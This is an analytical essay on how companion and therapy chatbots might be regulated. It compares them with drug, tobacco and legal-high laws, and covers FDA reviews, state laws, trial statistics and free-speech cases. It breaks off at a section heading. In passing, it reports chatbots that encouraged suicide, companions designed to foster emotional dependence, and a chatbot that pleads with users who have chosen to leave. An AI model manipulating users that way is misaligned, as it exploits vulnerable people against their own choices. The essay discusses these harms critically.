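In 1937 an American company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous solvent, killing more than 100 people. Congress responded the next year by requiring makers to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required proof that a drug works. The FDA approves a drug for a stated use, such as treating major depression in adults, and weighs its benefits against its risks for that use. For example, it may accept hair loss as a side effect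 of a cancer treatment but not of a headache pill.

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules by their potential for abuse, their accepted medical uses and the dependence they cause. Heroin is in Schedule I because officials consider it to have a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. Oxycodone, a strong painkiller, is in Schedule II, and Valium is in Schedule IV. Congress excluded alcohol and tobacco by name, although both would rate high for abuse and dependence.

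Some medicines are safe only if a professional supervises their use. American law lets pharmacists supply these only on a prescription, so a doctor can examine the patient, choose the dose and stop the treatment.

A cigarette has no medical benefit to weigh against its risks, so Congress wrote a different test for tobacco in 2009. The maker of a new tobacco product must show that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA considers the effect on the whole population, including whether the product would make smokers more likely to quit and non-smokers more likely to start. An e-cigarette that helped 50,000 smokers to switch but attracted 200,000 teenagers might well fail, even if it were much less harmful than a cigarette.

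The tobacco test suits companion chatbots better than the test for medicines does, because people use them mostly for company rather than treatment. A regulator could ask whether a companion helps isolated people reconnect with others, and whether it attracts teenagers who would otherwise spend the evening with friends.

The record of the tobacco test is discouraging, though. E-cigarettes were already widely sold when the FDA extended the rules to them in 2016, and the agency let most of them stay on sale while their makers prepared applications. By a court-ordered deadline in September 2020, companies had applied to sell more than six million products. The FDA has authorised only a few dozen e-cigarettes, and shops have sold many unauthorised disposable ones. Companion chatbots have also spread before any regulator could test them. On some platforms users have created millions of characters,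 so an agency would first have to decide whether to test the platform or each character.

### New Zealand offers to approve legal highs

New Zealand is one of two countries that have tried to regulate products by their effect on the mind, whatever they contain. It had between 200 and 300 unregulated psychoactive substances by 2013, according to the New Zealand Law Society's *Legal high act failing to meet objectives*. When the government banned one, manufacturers could alter the molecule slightly and sell the result. The New Zealand Parliament's *Psychoactive Substances Act 2013* ended this practice by reversing the burden of proof. It prohibits every psychoactive product until the regulator has assessed it, but the regulator should approve any product that poses "no more than a low risk of harm". An expert committee considers, among other things, whether the product could kill or cause physical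 or psychological dependence, and how much it might appeal to vulnerable people. The maker does not have to show any medical benefit, so Parliament in effect accepted that adults may take a drug for pleasure if it is safe enough.

The Act's definition covers any "substance, mixture, preparation, article, device, or thing" that can affect the user's mind by any means. On their own, those words might describe a ghost train or a companion chatbot. But the Act applies only where the primary purpose is to induce a psychoactive effect, and it excludes food, alcohol, tobacco and medicines. An AI law triggered by "effects on the mind" would need similar limits, and in most cases they would determine whether the law applied.

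The Act let some products stay on sale with interim approval. Many residents objected to the shops and their customers, and in May 2014 Parliament amended the Act to cancel all the interim approvals. The amendment also banned using animal tests to support applications. In Scoop's *Psychoactive Substances Amendment Act passed*, Tony Ryall, a minister, said such tests were necessary for medicines but not justifiable for recreational drugs. The expert committee may still consider overseas animal trials, but only if they show that a product is too dangerous.

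Stewart Jessamine, a senior health official, said in the NZ Drug Foundation's *Our psycho psychoactive legislation* that no product could then gain approval without animal testing. Applications under the law therefore could not succeed. By April 2024 the New Zealand Ministry of Health had received no applications and approved no products. People still sought highs, and coroners provisionally linked about 40 deaths to illicit synthetic cannabinoids in the year from mid-2017. Nobody can know whether approved products would have kept those people away from illicit ones.

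An approval system needs a test that a safe product could pass. If a law required companies to prove that their companion chatbots do not displace human relationships, but scientists had no accepted way to measure displacement, no company could win approval. The law would in effect ban companion chatbots, even though it appeared to allow licensed ones.

### Britain bans what affects the mind

The United Kingdom's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 makes it a crime to produce or supply a psychoactive substance for people to consume, with exceptions for alcohol, tobacco, caffeine, food and medicines. It has no process for approving other substances. The Act defines a substance as psychoactive if it affects someone's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. The government's scientific advisers, the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, warned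 in 2015 that prosecutors would struggle to prove that new substances were psychoactive, because the only conclusive evidence is their effect on people who take them.

The difficulties began before the Act took effect. In March 2016 the Advisory Council said that the Act did not cover "poppers", inhaled liquids that give a brief rush, because they widen blood vessels and affect the brain only indirectly. The government agreed, but in 2018 the Court of Appeal held in *R v Rochester*, a case about nitrous oxide, that indirect effects count too, which put the legal status of poppers in doubt again. Nitrous oxide caused another problem because hospitals use it as an anaesthetic. Two trials collapsed in 2017 over whether it was an exempt medicine. The Court of Appeal later ruled that canisters sold for parties were not medicines.

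The Act did achieve its most visible aim. The Home Office reported in 2018 that more than 300 shops had closed or stopped selling these substances. It also found that street dealers had taken over some of the trade and that rough sleepers and prisoners were still using synthetic cannabinoids.

British judges and scientists disagreed about indirect effects even for a chemical whose action a laboratory can trace. A chatbot affects mental functioning and emotional state only indirectly, through words, as novels, sermons and text messages do. A statute that borrowed the British definition but dropped the requirement of a substance would cover all of these. Legislators therefore need to name the kind of product they mean and the harm they want to prevent.

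### Bernstein's public health proposal

In *From Bans to Recalls* (2026), the law professor Gaia Bernstein proposes rules for AI companions, including companion features in general assistants such as ChatGPT. She describes three layers of harm. Companions without adequate guardrails have encouraged suicide and sexually exploited minors. Their makers design them to create attachment and emotional dependence. Companions may also stop children from developing social skills and weaken the skills adults already have.

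American regulators treat software as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. A company can therefore sell an AI companion that affects users' mental health without seeking approval, as long as the company doesn't claim that it treats anything. Bernstein would base regulation on a product's actual impact instead of its intended use. Before launching a new companion, a company would have to show that the product operates within guardrails, does not encourage excessive use and does not displace human relationships.

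Shifting the burden of proof creates a circular problem that the proposal does not fully resolve. A regulator would need to know a product's impact to decide whether the company must run the tests that measure it. In practice, legislators would have to choose a category, such as chatbots that simulate friendship, on the evidence they already have. The shift helps once a product is in the category, but it cannot justify the choice of category. For evidence, Bernstein relies partly on research into social media and screen time, while acknowledging that scientists still debate it.

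Approval would come too late for companions already on sale, so recall is the most urgent tool in the proposal. An agency could order an unsafe companion off the market until the company fixed it. Carmakers and makers of medical devices start most recalls themselves, but Bernstein argues that they do so because a regulator could force them. Recalling software is easier than recalling a car, because the company can remove a harmful feature with a remote update. Some carmakers already correct defects this way. If a maker refused to comply, even one based abroad, app stores could remove its companion.

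On this view, laws that keep AI companions away from minors, such as the GUARD Act, are recalls, which supporters and critics wrongly call bans. The laws do not cover customer service bots or travel planners, and a company can return to the market with a safer design. Calling them recalls has a political purpose, since voters who dislike a "nanny state" may accept the recall of a dangerous product. Bernstein does not count a law as a recall if it lets parents consent to companions, because some minors would still have access.

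The comparison with a recall fits some laws better than others. New York lists unsafe features, so a company that removes them can offer its chatbot to children again. Under the GUARD Act, a company could return only with a product that was no longer a companion, and no agency would examine an improved version and readmit it. A recall also normally follows a finding that a particular product is defective, whereas the GUARD Act would apply to all companions, however carefully they were designed. That may be good policy for children, but it is more like refusing to license a class of drug than recalling a bad batch.

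Recalls would also affect people who are already attached. Bernstein notes that adults in intimate relationships with AI companions became greatly distressed when a new version changed the companion's personality, and concludes that regulators should act before more people form such attachments. But the same evidence suggests that a sudden recall could do harm. Doctors reduce the dose of some drugs gradually because stopping at once is dangerous, and a regulator might have to require something similar for AI companions, such as several weeks' notice and a person to talk to.

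### Chatbots that claim to treat patients

Chatbots sold as treatment already come under the medical rules in the United States, but none has passed them. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that by September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 medical devices that use AI, but none that use generative AI.

In November 2025, an FDA advisory committee discussed what evidence the agency should require for a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy (*Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary*, 2025). Members thought it could reach people who now wait for care or go without. They also feared that it would miss signs of suicidal intent, give unsafe advice, encourage overuse, or change its behaviour after an update. They wanted trials that compared it with something better than a waiting list, measured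 both symptoms and how well patients coped with daily life, and counted the dangerous moments it failed to detect.

The agency then asked about versions with less supervision. The committee would consider sale without a prescription only for people whose mild depression a clinician had already diagnosed. It saw much greater risk in a chatbot that diagnosed depression by itself, and the greatest risk in one that diagnosed and treated several conditions. For children, it wanted continuous supervision by clinicians and separate large trials, and it was strongly uncomfortable with any use without a prescription. Prescription rules rest on the same reasoning, that a product needs stronger evidence when professionals supervise its use less.

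The best-known trial leaves gaps in the evidence. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth College told the committee about Therabot, a chatbot his team trained on therapeutic conversations written by experts. In a randomised trial published in 2025, 106 adults had access to Therabot for four weeks and 104 stayed on a waiting list. Symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders improved considerably more in the first group. But staff read the messages in near real time and stepped in when necessary, so the trial tested a chatbot supervised by clinicians. A comparison with a waiting list also cannot separate the effect of the therapy from that of receiving some attention.

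In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which sets no policy. According to a law firm's summary, Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA would judge risk on two scales: how independently the software acts, and how bad the consequences are if someone relies on a wrong answer. A chatbot that explains what a panic attack is would score low on both. One that told a patient to stop taking lithium would score high on the second, and higher on the first if it could also cancel the prescription.

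The paper acknowledges that nobody can test every conversation a chatbot might have. According to MedTech Dive, the paper suggests assessing chatbots' competence roughly as medicine assesses doctors, through examinations, supervision and public reporting. It also raises the possibility that the agency could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

The FDA is already trying this on a small scale. In its TEMPO pilot, selected companies may treat certain Medicare patients without first getting FDA authorisation while they collect data on the results. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot*, one of these companies, Limbic, has an AI voice phone patients for 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy, and a clinician oversees the treatment. Limbic may not use the exemption to sell the service elsewhere, and the agency expects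 participants to apply for authorisation eventually, according to the FDA's *TEMPO Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions*.

None of this covers the chatbots that most people use, because their makers don't claim to treat mental illness. Nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had asked an AI chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to a *Science & Tech Spotlight* from GAO, the investigative office of the U.S. Congress. Diana Zuckerman, a health researcher who addressed the advisory committee, called the line between wellness products and medical devices flawed because a user's mild problem can quickly become a crisis.

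### Utah and Illinois

Utah passed a law on mental health chatbots in March 2025 without waiting for the FDA. It covers a chatbot that talks much as a therapist would if the company presents it as therapy or if "a reasonable person would believe" that it can provide therapy. The second condition partly matches Bernstein's position, because a company cannot escape the law simply by avoiding medical claims. The chatbot must disclose that it is AI, and the company may not sell users' health information or use what they say to target adverts at them. No official has to approve the chatbot before its release, but a company gains some legal protection if it files a policy with the state that explains how licensed therapists helped to develop the chatbot and how the company tests it for safety.

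Illinois went much further in August 2025. Only licensed professionals may provide therapy there, and they may not let AI communicate with clients therapeutically or make independent decisions about treatment. They may use AI for paperwork and, with consent and review, for tasks such as keeping notes. Each violation can cost $10,000.

Illinois's law on AI therapy regulates a profession and has no procedure for testing a product. A chatbot that outperformed human therapists in ten good trials would still be illegal as a therapist. Telephone therapy like Limbic's would also be hard to reconcile with the statute, even with a clinician overseeing it.

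The Illinois law also gives companies a reason to avoid saying what their products do. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that people in Illinois who tried to download Ash, an app built for emotional support, instead saw a message urging them to complain to their legislators. General assistants remained available, so a distressed person in Chicago could still confide in a chatbot, just not one designed with mental health in mind.

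### What a trial can rule out

Even a good trial can miss a harm that is rare but affects many people once a product is popular. If a harm affects a proportion *p* of users, the chance that a trial of *n* users sees no case of it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually treat a rate as ruled out if it would produce so clean a result less than 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately:

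**highest plausible rate = 3 ÷ number of users in the trial**

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). The table applies it to a chatbot that later reaches 100 million people.

| Trial users, none harmed | Highest plausible rate of harm | People harmed at that rate among 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 106 (as many as used Therabot) | about 1 in 35 | 2.8 million |
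| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |

The last column gives upper limits, and the true number could be zero. But a trial of 3,000 people, large by medical standards, cannot rule out a harm that affects slightly fewer than 1 user in 1,000. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, even one case would have only a 3% chance of appearing in the trial, and the product would harm 1,000 people among 100 million users.

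The calculation assumes that investigators can recognise the harm, but many of the harms that people attribute to chatbots also happen without them. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If a chatbot raised that to 15 among its users, a trial would need more than 20 million people in each group for a year to have a good chance of detecting the difference. No company could run a trial that large before launch, and it would be unreasonable for legislators to require one.

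### Watching the product after launch

Drug regulators therefore keep collecting evidence after a medicine goes on sale. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects, and manufacturers must pass on the serious ones. These reports work best for unusual harms. Doctors in Germany and Australia connected thalidomide with limb defects because the defects were so rare that even a small cluster stood out.

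Reports of side effects work badly when the side effect is a common illness. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999, and when a patient in his sixties who took it had a heart attack, his doctor had little reason to blame the drug. The clearest evidence came from a later randomised trial of about 2,600 people. Those taking Vioxx had roughly twice as many heart attacks and strokes as those taking a placebo, and the difference appeared after 18 months. The manufacturer, Merck, withdrew the drug in 2004, after tens of millions of people had taken it.

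A chatbot regulator would need both reports of harm and comparisons between groups of users. Reports could reveal distinctive events, such as a chatbot helping a user plan a suicide. A chatbot regulator could learn more from such reports than a drug regulator can, because the conversation may survive. A coroner can then read what the chatbot said, though the transcript does not show what the user would have done without the chatbot. Loneliness and depression are common anyway, so only comparisons between groups will show whether chatbots affect them. Companies already make such comparisons when they give a new feature to some users and withhold it from others, but they usually measure whether people stay or subscribe. A regulator could require them to measure loneliness and sleep as well, and to hand over the results.

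Bernstein proposes requiring companies to report harms and changes in use, such as the hours people spend with a companion. Monitoring would last as long as the product, because both the model and the company's incentives can change after launch. Bernstein's reply to the complaint that this would burden companies is that they already collect the data for advertising and training. That seems fair for hours of use but less convincing for loneliness, which companies would have to ask users about. Private conversations are also more sensitive than blood pressure records.

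### Dose, purpose and updates

A trial could measure the effect of giving people access to a companion chatbot for six months without defining a dose. Critics of the medical model point out that a drug trial tests a fixed amount of a fixed substance, while two people who use the same chatbot for an hour have different conversations, which they help to write. Psychotherapy varies in the same way, and researchers have tested it for decades by assigning some people to therapy and comparing their average results with those of others. An average could hide a group that the chatbot harms, so the trial would need to recruit enough lonely and depressed users to examine them separately.

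A more serious difficulty is that a chatbot has no single purpose. The FDA can decide how much nausea is acceptable because it knows whether the drug treats cancer or a cold. A general assistant might help someone write a cover letter and later console them about the rejection. No regulator can sensibly add up those benefits and subtract the harm to a different user who became dependent. The tobacco test doesn't require a single purpose, because it judges effects on the whole population, but it covers products with few benefits to count.

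One reply is to require approval only for health claims. A company that says its chatbot relieves depression would have to prove it, and other chatbots would stay on sale under ordinary law. This would fit the FDA's existing powers, but it would leave out most companions, including one that talks every evening to a divorced man about his children and never mentions therapy. Companies have noticed the gap. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer for device makers, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools in health care were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Utah's reasonable-person test would make the rules harder to avoid, though a company could still argue that no reasonable person would mistake a flirtatious cartoon character for a therapist.

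Updates could make any approval out of date. The FDA already has a partial answer for other AI devices, called a predetermined change control plan. The maker describes in advance what it expects to change and how it will test each change, and does not need a new approval if it keeps to the plan. That is harder if the maker rents its model from another company, which may alter the model without asking. The discussion paper suggests that model developers could voluntarily give the agency confidential information about their models, and that contracts could require them to warn device makers about updates. Zuckerman told the advisory committee that evaluating constantly changing systems was close to impossible for an agency as short of resources as the FDA.

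### The cost of waiting

Approval also keeps good products from people who need them. Bernstein's earlier Brookings commentary, *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025), says the process takes about nine years for a drug and seven for a medical device. If ChatGPT had begun a nine-year process at its launch in late 2022, it would come out in late 2031. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

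The economist Sam Peltzman made the classic version of this argument in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). After Congress required proof of effectiveness in 1962, the number of new drugs each year fell by more than half, and Peltzman estimated that patients lost more from missing good drugs than they gained from avoiding bad ones. Critics replied that the decline had begun before the law. Even so, regulators do have the bias toward caution that worried Peltzman, because an official who approves a dangerous product may have to explain it to grieving parents on television, while the people a delayed product would have helped seldom know who they are.

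Bernstein answers that a refusal is not final. More than a third of drug applications first receive a letter listing deficiencies, and most companies that resubmit eventually succeed. This is reassuring for companies that can afford to resubmit, but a small developer with a gentler AI companion might run out of money, while an established company with a billion users could easily pay for the trials.

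Staged release would reduce the delay. A company could offer a new companion to 3,000 adults, then to 30,000 and then to 300,000, moving on only if a specified harm did not appear. Each stage would rule out a rate of harm ten times lower than the one before, and at three months per stage the process would take nine months. If a lottery decided who got access first, those still waiting would form a comparison group. However, a three-month stage cannot detect dependence that takes a year to develop. The company would therefore have to keep following the first 3,000 users as the product spread, and the regulator would need the power to halt or reverse the release.

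Approval could also make it harder for people to sue over a product that later harms them. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen warned the advisory committee that companies may use an authorisation to defend themselves against claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a high-risk medical device blocks most lawsuits under state law over its design. If the same rule applied to companions, a family might be unable to sue over a danger that the approval trial had been too small to detect.

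## The case against a special regime: speech, benefits and ordinary liability

Opponents of a special regime for chatbots would rather rely on lawsuits, which federal approval might block. Fraud, negligence and the sale of dangerous products are already unlawful, even when a chatbot is involved, and a family with a real grievance can go to court. These critics object to officials deciding in advance what a chatbot may talk about, how warmly and for how long.

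### Words and their effect on listeners

Unlike a psychoactive drug, a chatbot affects people through language. Liberal states punish some speech, including threats, libels and fraudulent promises, but they don't require speakers to get a licence because of how listeners may feel afterwards. A novel can leave a reader miserable for a week, and a preacher can persuade a widow to give away her savings, but few people want an agency to test novels or sermons before release.

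In the United States, judges enforce this principle through the First Amendment, and the outcome often depends on which test they apply. When a law restricts speech because of its content, they normally apply strict scrutiny. The government must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. Laws that burden speech only incidentally face intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a reasonable fit between the law and that interest. Laws that regulate conduct usually need only a rational basis, and almost any plausible reason is enough.

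In 2005 California banned shops from selling or renting violent video games to anyone under 18. The Supreme Court struck the law down by seven votes to two in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). California argued that games differ from books because the player takes part in the violence. Justice Antonin Scalia answered that readers had been making choices for characters in adventure books since 1969, and that the Grimms' fairy tales are violent too. The state's research showed correlation rather than causation, and the effects it found were small, about the same as those of television. Two of the seven justices preferred a narrower ruling and warned against assuming that a new technology is just like the old ones. Their warning applies better to a companion chatbot that remembers what a child confides in it than to the games of 2005.

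Companies rely on *Brown* when a state restricts what minors can do online. NetChoice (2024), a trade group for large internet companies, began its complaint against a Tennessee law with the Court's statement that minors have significant free speech rights. A federal ban on AI companions for minors would face the same objection, as would New York's list of unsafe features.

### Age checks and talk therapy

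The Court was more accommodating in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). Texas requires websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. The justices applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that because states may keep such material from children, they may also check visitors' ages, and that the burden on adults is incidental.

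Read strictly, this helps only with speech that states could already deny to children, which does not include a chatbot's help with fractions or sympathy about a bad day. But some judges have gone further. Masnick and Gellis, who write for the technology site Techdirt, complain that age verification is spreading beyond pornography, and cite a federal appeals court's decision in June 2026 to uphold Ohio's restrictions on minors' use of social media. The same month, a federal judge blocked Nebraska's age checks and parental consent rules for social media but let stand a dashboard through which parents can monitor a child's account, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026). Courts may likewise uphold some chatbot restrictions and block others.

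*Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) concerned talk therapy, which is closer to what a companion does. Colorado banned therapy intended to change a young client's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor who uses only talk, challenged the ban, and a federal appeals court treated it as a rule about professional conduct that happened to involve speech. On 31 March the Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to one (Howe, 2026, *Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado's ban*). Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that, as applied to Chiles, the law regulated "speech as speech" and discriminated by viewpoint. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny, and strongly hinted that the ban would fail. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, arguing that the state was only holding Chiles to the standard of care that other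 medical professionals must follow.

Like talk therapy, many chatbot conversations are private, consist of words and aim to change how the listener feels or behaves. If a state cannot avoid strict scrutiny by calling talk therapy a treatment, it may not be able to do so by calling chatbot conversations a product. However, the ruling depended on the law favouring one viewpoint. Justice Elena Kagan suggested in a concurring opinion that a law restricting the content of therapy without taking sides would raise "a different and more difficult question". Illinois's ban on AI therapy is closer to that kind of law, since it applies whatever the chatbot advises.

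Rules about how chatbots describe themselves may be more vulnerable to free-speech challenges. California will require reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling a child that it is conscious, but the chatbot may say that it is not. A company could call this viewpoint discrimination on a question that philosophers still dispute. The state would reply that it is stopping a seller from making unfounded claims about its product, as consumer law has long allowed it to do.

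### Whether a chatbot's output counts as speech

Unlike Chiles, a language model may not be a person with opinions. *Same old playbook, new target*, from the American free speech group FIRE, argues that the rights belong to developers, who express themselves by designing the chatbot, and to users, who do so by choosing their prompts. On this view, a state that punishes a chatbot's "misleading" replies is punishing speech, even though software composed them.

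The company behind Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters, made a similar argument in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself following months of conversations with its chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims go ahead. American Action Forum's *AI Companions* notes that the judge was not prepared to hold that a language model's output is speech. She also treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas expressed in it.

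This was an early ruling by one trial judge, and it left the question open. No appeal court reviewed it, because Character.AI and its co-defendant Google settled with Garcia in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*.

The user's right to listen is probably a firmer basis for protecting chatbot output than the developer's right to speak. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of the people receiving the mail, not those of the foreign governments sending it. Someone who asks a chatbot about abortion law has a similar interest in an uncensored answer. If chatbot output had no protection, a state could ban chatbot answers that criticise its governor.

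Few courts have tested chatbot laws directly, and the main AI cases of 2026 did not concern companions. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* describes a suit in which Elon Musk's xAI claimed that a Colorado AI law would force its chatbot, Grok, to promote the state's ideological views. The case could test whether a developer's tuning of a model counts as expression. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that xAI failed in September to block a Minnesota ban on tools that make fake nude images.

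States' more promising reply is that they are regulating design rather than speech. In August 2026 a judge refused to block a California law on addictive social media feeds for minors, ruling that a personalised feed is a "mirror" of the user's own interests and not speech, according to Stanciuc's *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (2026). Another federal judge had blocked an Arkansas law that prohibited social media companies from using features they knew could cause harm. That judge thought the law covered too much protected speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025).

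One difference is that California's law named a specific feature, while Arkansas's described an effect that almost anything on a platform might have. A chatbot law against random card draws or midnight notifications would resemble California's. A ban on flattery is harder to defend as a rule about design, because you can only tell whether a chatbot has flattered someone by reading what it said.

### Europe allows more

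European judges start instead from Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects free expression but lets governments restrict it where this is "necessary in a democratic society" for purposes that include protecting health and the rights of others. They ask whether the restriction is proportionate, and they give governments more room to restrict commercial speech than political speech.

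Even political speech has less protection in Europe than in America. The United Kingdom bans paid political advertising on television and radio. An animal rights group that had been refused a slot challenged the ban and lost in the British courts in 2008. It then went to the European Court of Human Rights, which upheld the ban in 2013 by nine votes to eight. The majority accepted that broadcasting has an unusually immediate and powerful effect, and noted that the group could still use newspapers, leaflets and the internet. An American court would almost certainly have struck the ban down.

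A European company could still argue that a rule against manipulative chatbots goes too far, but it could not win merely by showing that the rule restricts words because of their effect on people. Canada's Supreme Court took much the same approach when it upheld Quebec's ban on advertising to children. The speech argument against a special regime is therefore strongest in the United States, where most of the leading chatbot companies are based.

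### What adults want from a companion

A second argument, which does not depend on any constitution, is that adults choose AI companions for their own reasons, and officials should respect those reasons even if they find them sad. ITIF's *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* points out that users can try out sides of their personality that they would not show in public, and can talk at hours when their friends are asleep. It objects that state bills focus on the risks.

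John Stuart Mill's general principle in *On Liberty* (1859) was that society may use force against someone to prevent harm to others, but that "his own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." Nobody has to prove that a crime novel will improve their health before buying it, and a man who spends his evenings with an AI companion should not have to prove that it makes him less lonely. Officials who say the companion displaces human relationships assume that better ones were available to him, but he may have left a violent marriage or simply find people tiring.

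Mill's principle leaves room to ask whether a choice was really the person's own. In *Harm to Self* (1986), the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that the state may step in when someone chooses in ignorance or under compulsion, and that this respects their autonomy. Supporters of the older regimes can describe many of their rules this way. An adult did not choose to receive a subliminal message, and a gambler who meant to leave at nine did not exactly choose to stay until midnight. The argument from choice therefore rules out banning AI companions for adults on the ground that such friendships are undignified, but it gives little support to a company whose chatbot pleads with users who have chosen to leave.

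ITIF's position is narrower than its paper's title suggests. It accepts that random rewards and tokens in chatbots can exploit children, as gambling-like features in video games do, and considers rules against them reasonable. It takes the same view of requiring disclosure and professional involvement in mental health chatbots. It objects to bans and broad duties. For example, a North Carolina bill would impose a "duty of loyalty" on companies, and ITIF expects companies to restrict AI companions for everyone if they are unsure what that duty means.

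For children, the argument from choice is about parents' choices. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* criticizes the bill for "cutting parents out of the equation". EFF, a civil liberties group, objects that even a revised version would subject families to age checks tied to sensitive personal or financial information. Its example is a parent on military deployment who sets up an AI storyteller for a young child. A rule that relies on parental consent would allow the storyteller, but such a rule works well only if parents know what their children are using.

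R Street Institute's *The GUARD Act Undermines the First Amendment and Parental Choice* adds that supporters of bans concentrate on a small number of terrible cases. It cites a Pew poll in which more American teenagers said that chatbots affected their lives for the better than for the worse. This is a fair objection to a blanket ban but a weaker one to a narrow safeguard, which, like a seat belt, can be worth having even if most people never need it.

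### Earlier alarms about new media

NetChoice (2026) began its complaint against the Nebraska law by listing things people once said endangered children, including books, films, rock music and video games. Critics of chatbot laws often cite this history, and some of it is embarrassing for regulators.

In 1915 the Supreme Court held that showing films was a business and not a form of speech, so Ohio's censors could go on inspecting every film before cinemas showed it. The judges thought films especially capable of evil because they were so attractive, and noted that children watched them alongside adults. The Court changed its mind in 1952, after New York had withdrawn the licence of an Italian film that officials considered sacrilegious. For 37 years, states could require pre-market approval for a medium because judges did not recognise it as speech. That history is a reason for caution about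 treating chatbot output as merely a product.

Comics came next. In *Seduction of the Innocent* (1954), the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed them for juvenile delinquency, relying largely on cases from his own clinics. After a Senate hearing, publishers adopted a code to head off legislation. The code banned the words "horror" and "terror" from titles and required good to triumph over evil. In 2012 the historian Carol Tilley, who had examined Wertham's papers, reported that he had altered and exaggerated what his young patients told him.

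These cases show that alarm is poor evidence of harm, but the next alarm could still be justified, as those about cigarettes and leaded petrol were. Chatbots also differ from comics because they can change what they say when a user mentions suicide. The history gives legislators good reason to demand experiments rather than anecdotes, and to put an expiry date on rules they pass before the experiments are done.

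### Suing after the harm

Critics would instead let companies release chatbots and make them pay for any damage the chatbots cause. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, people who sue chatbot companies typically claim defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

In many American courts, a product has a design defect if its maker could have reduced a foreseeable danger by adopting a reasonable alternative design. Suppose a companion chatbot offers a helpline when a user first mentions suicide but stops doing so after several hundred messages, and the user then dies by suicide. The family would have to show that a better design, such as a separate program that checks every message, was feasible and would probably have prevented the death.

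In a failure-to-warn claim, the family must show that the company knew, or should have known, of a danger that users would not expect, and that an adequate warning would have made a difference. If a company's own tests showed that its safeguards weakened in long conversations, the company would find it hard to justify keeping this from parents.

Negligence requires reasonable care. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

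**B < P × L**

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident and *L* the loss if it happens. Suppose a better crisis detector would cost $4 million a year and prevent, on average, one death, which a court values at $10 million. The company should install it. But suppose the detector also interrupted two million harmless conversations, and each interruption cost the user the equivalent of $5. The burden would rise to $14 million, and leaving the detector out would no longer be negligent. Judges seldom do the sum literally, but the formula shows why critics like negligence law. It counts the benefits that a precaution would destroy, and it does so for one product at a time.

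Courts have hesitated to apply product liability to words. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two readers against the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia. They had relied on the book, eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The judges held that product liability did not extend to the ideas in a book. The legal scholar Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero, whose work The Regulatory Review summarises, wants judges to apply product liability to AI software. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill described in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, would settle the matter by statute.

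The critics' free-speech argument conflicts with their other main argument, that people harmed by chatbots can rely on lawsuits instead of special rules. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment barred private injury claims as well as government regulation. If that were right, lawsuits over a chatbot's words would fail too, so anyone who offers them as the alternative has to concede that some of what a chatbot does is not protected speech. If a jury may punish a company for a careless design, it is hard to see why a legislature may not forbid the same design in advance in a clearly worded law.

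### The verdicts and lawsuits of 2026

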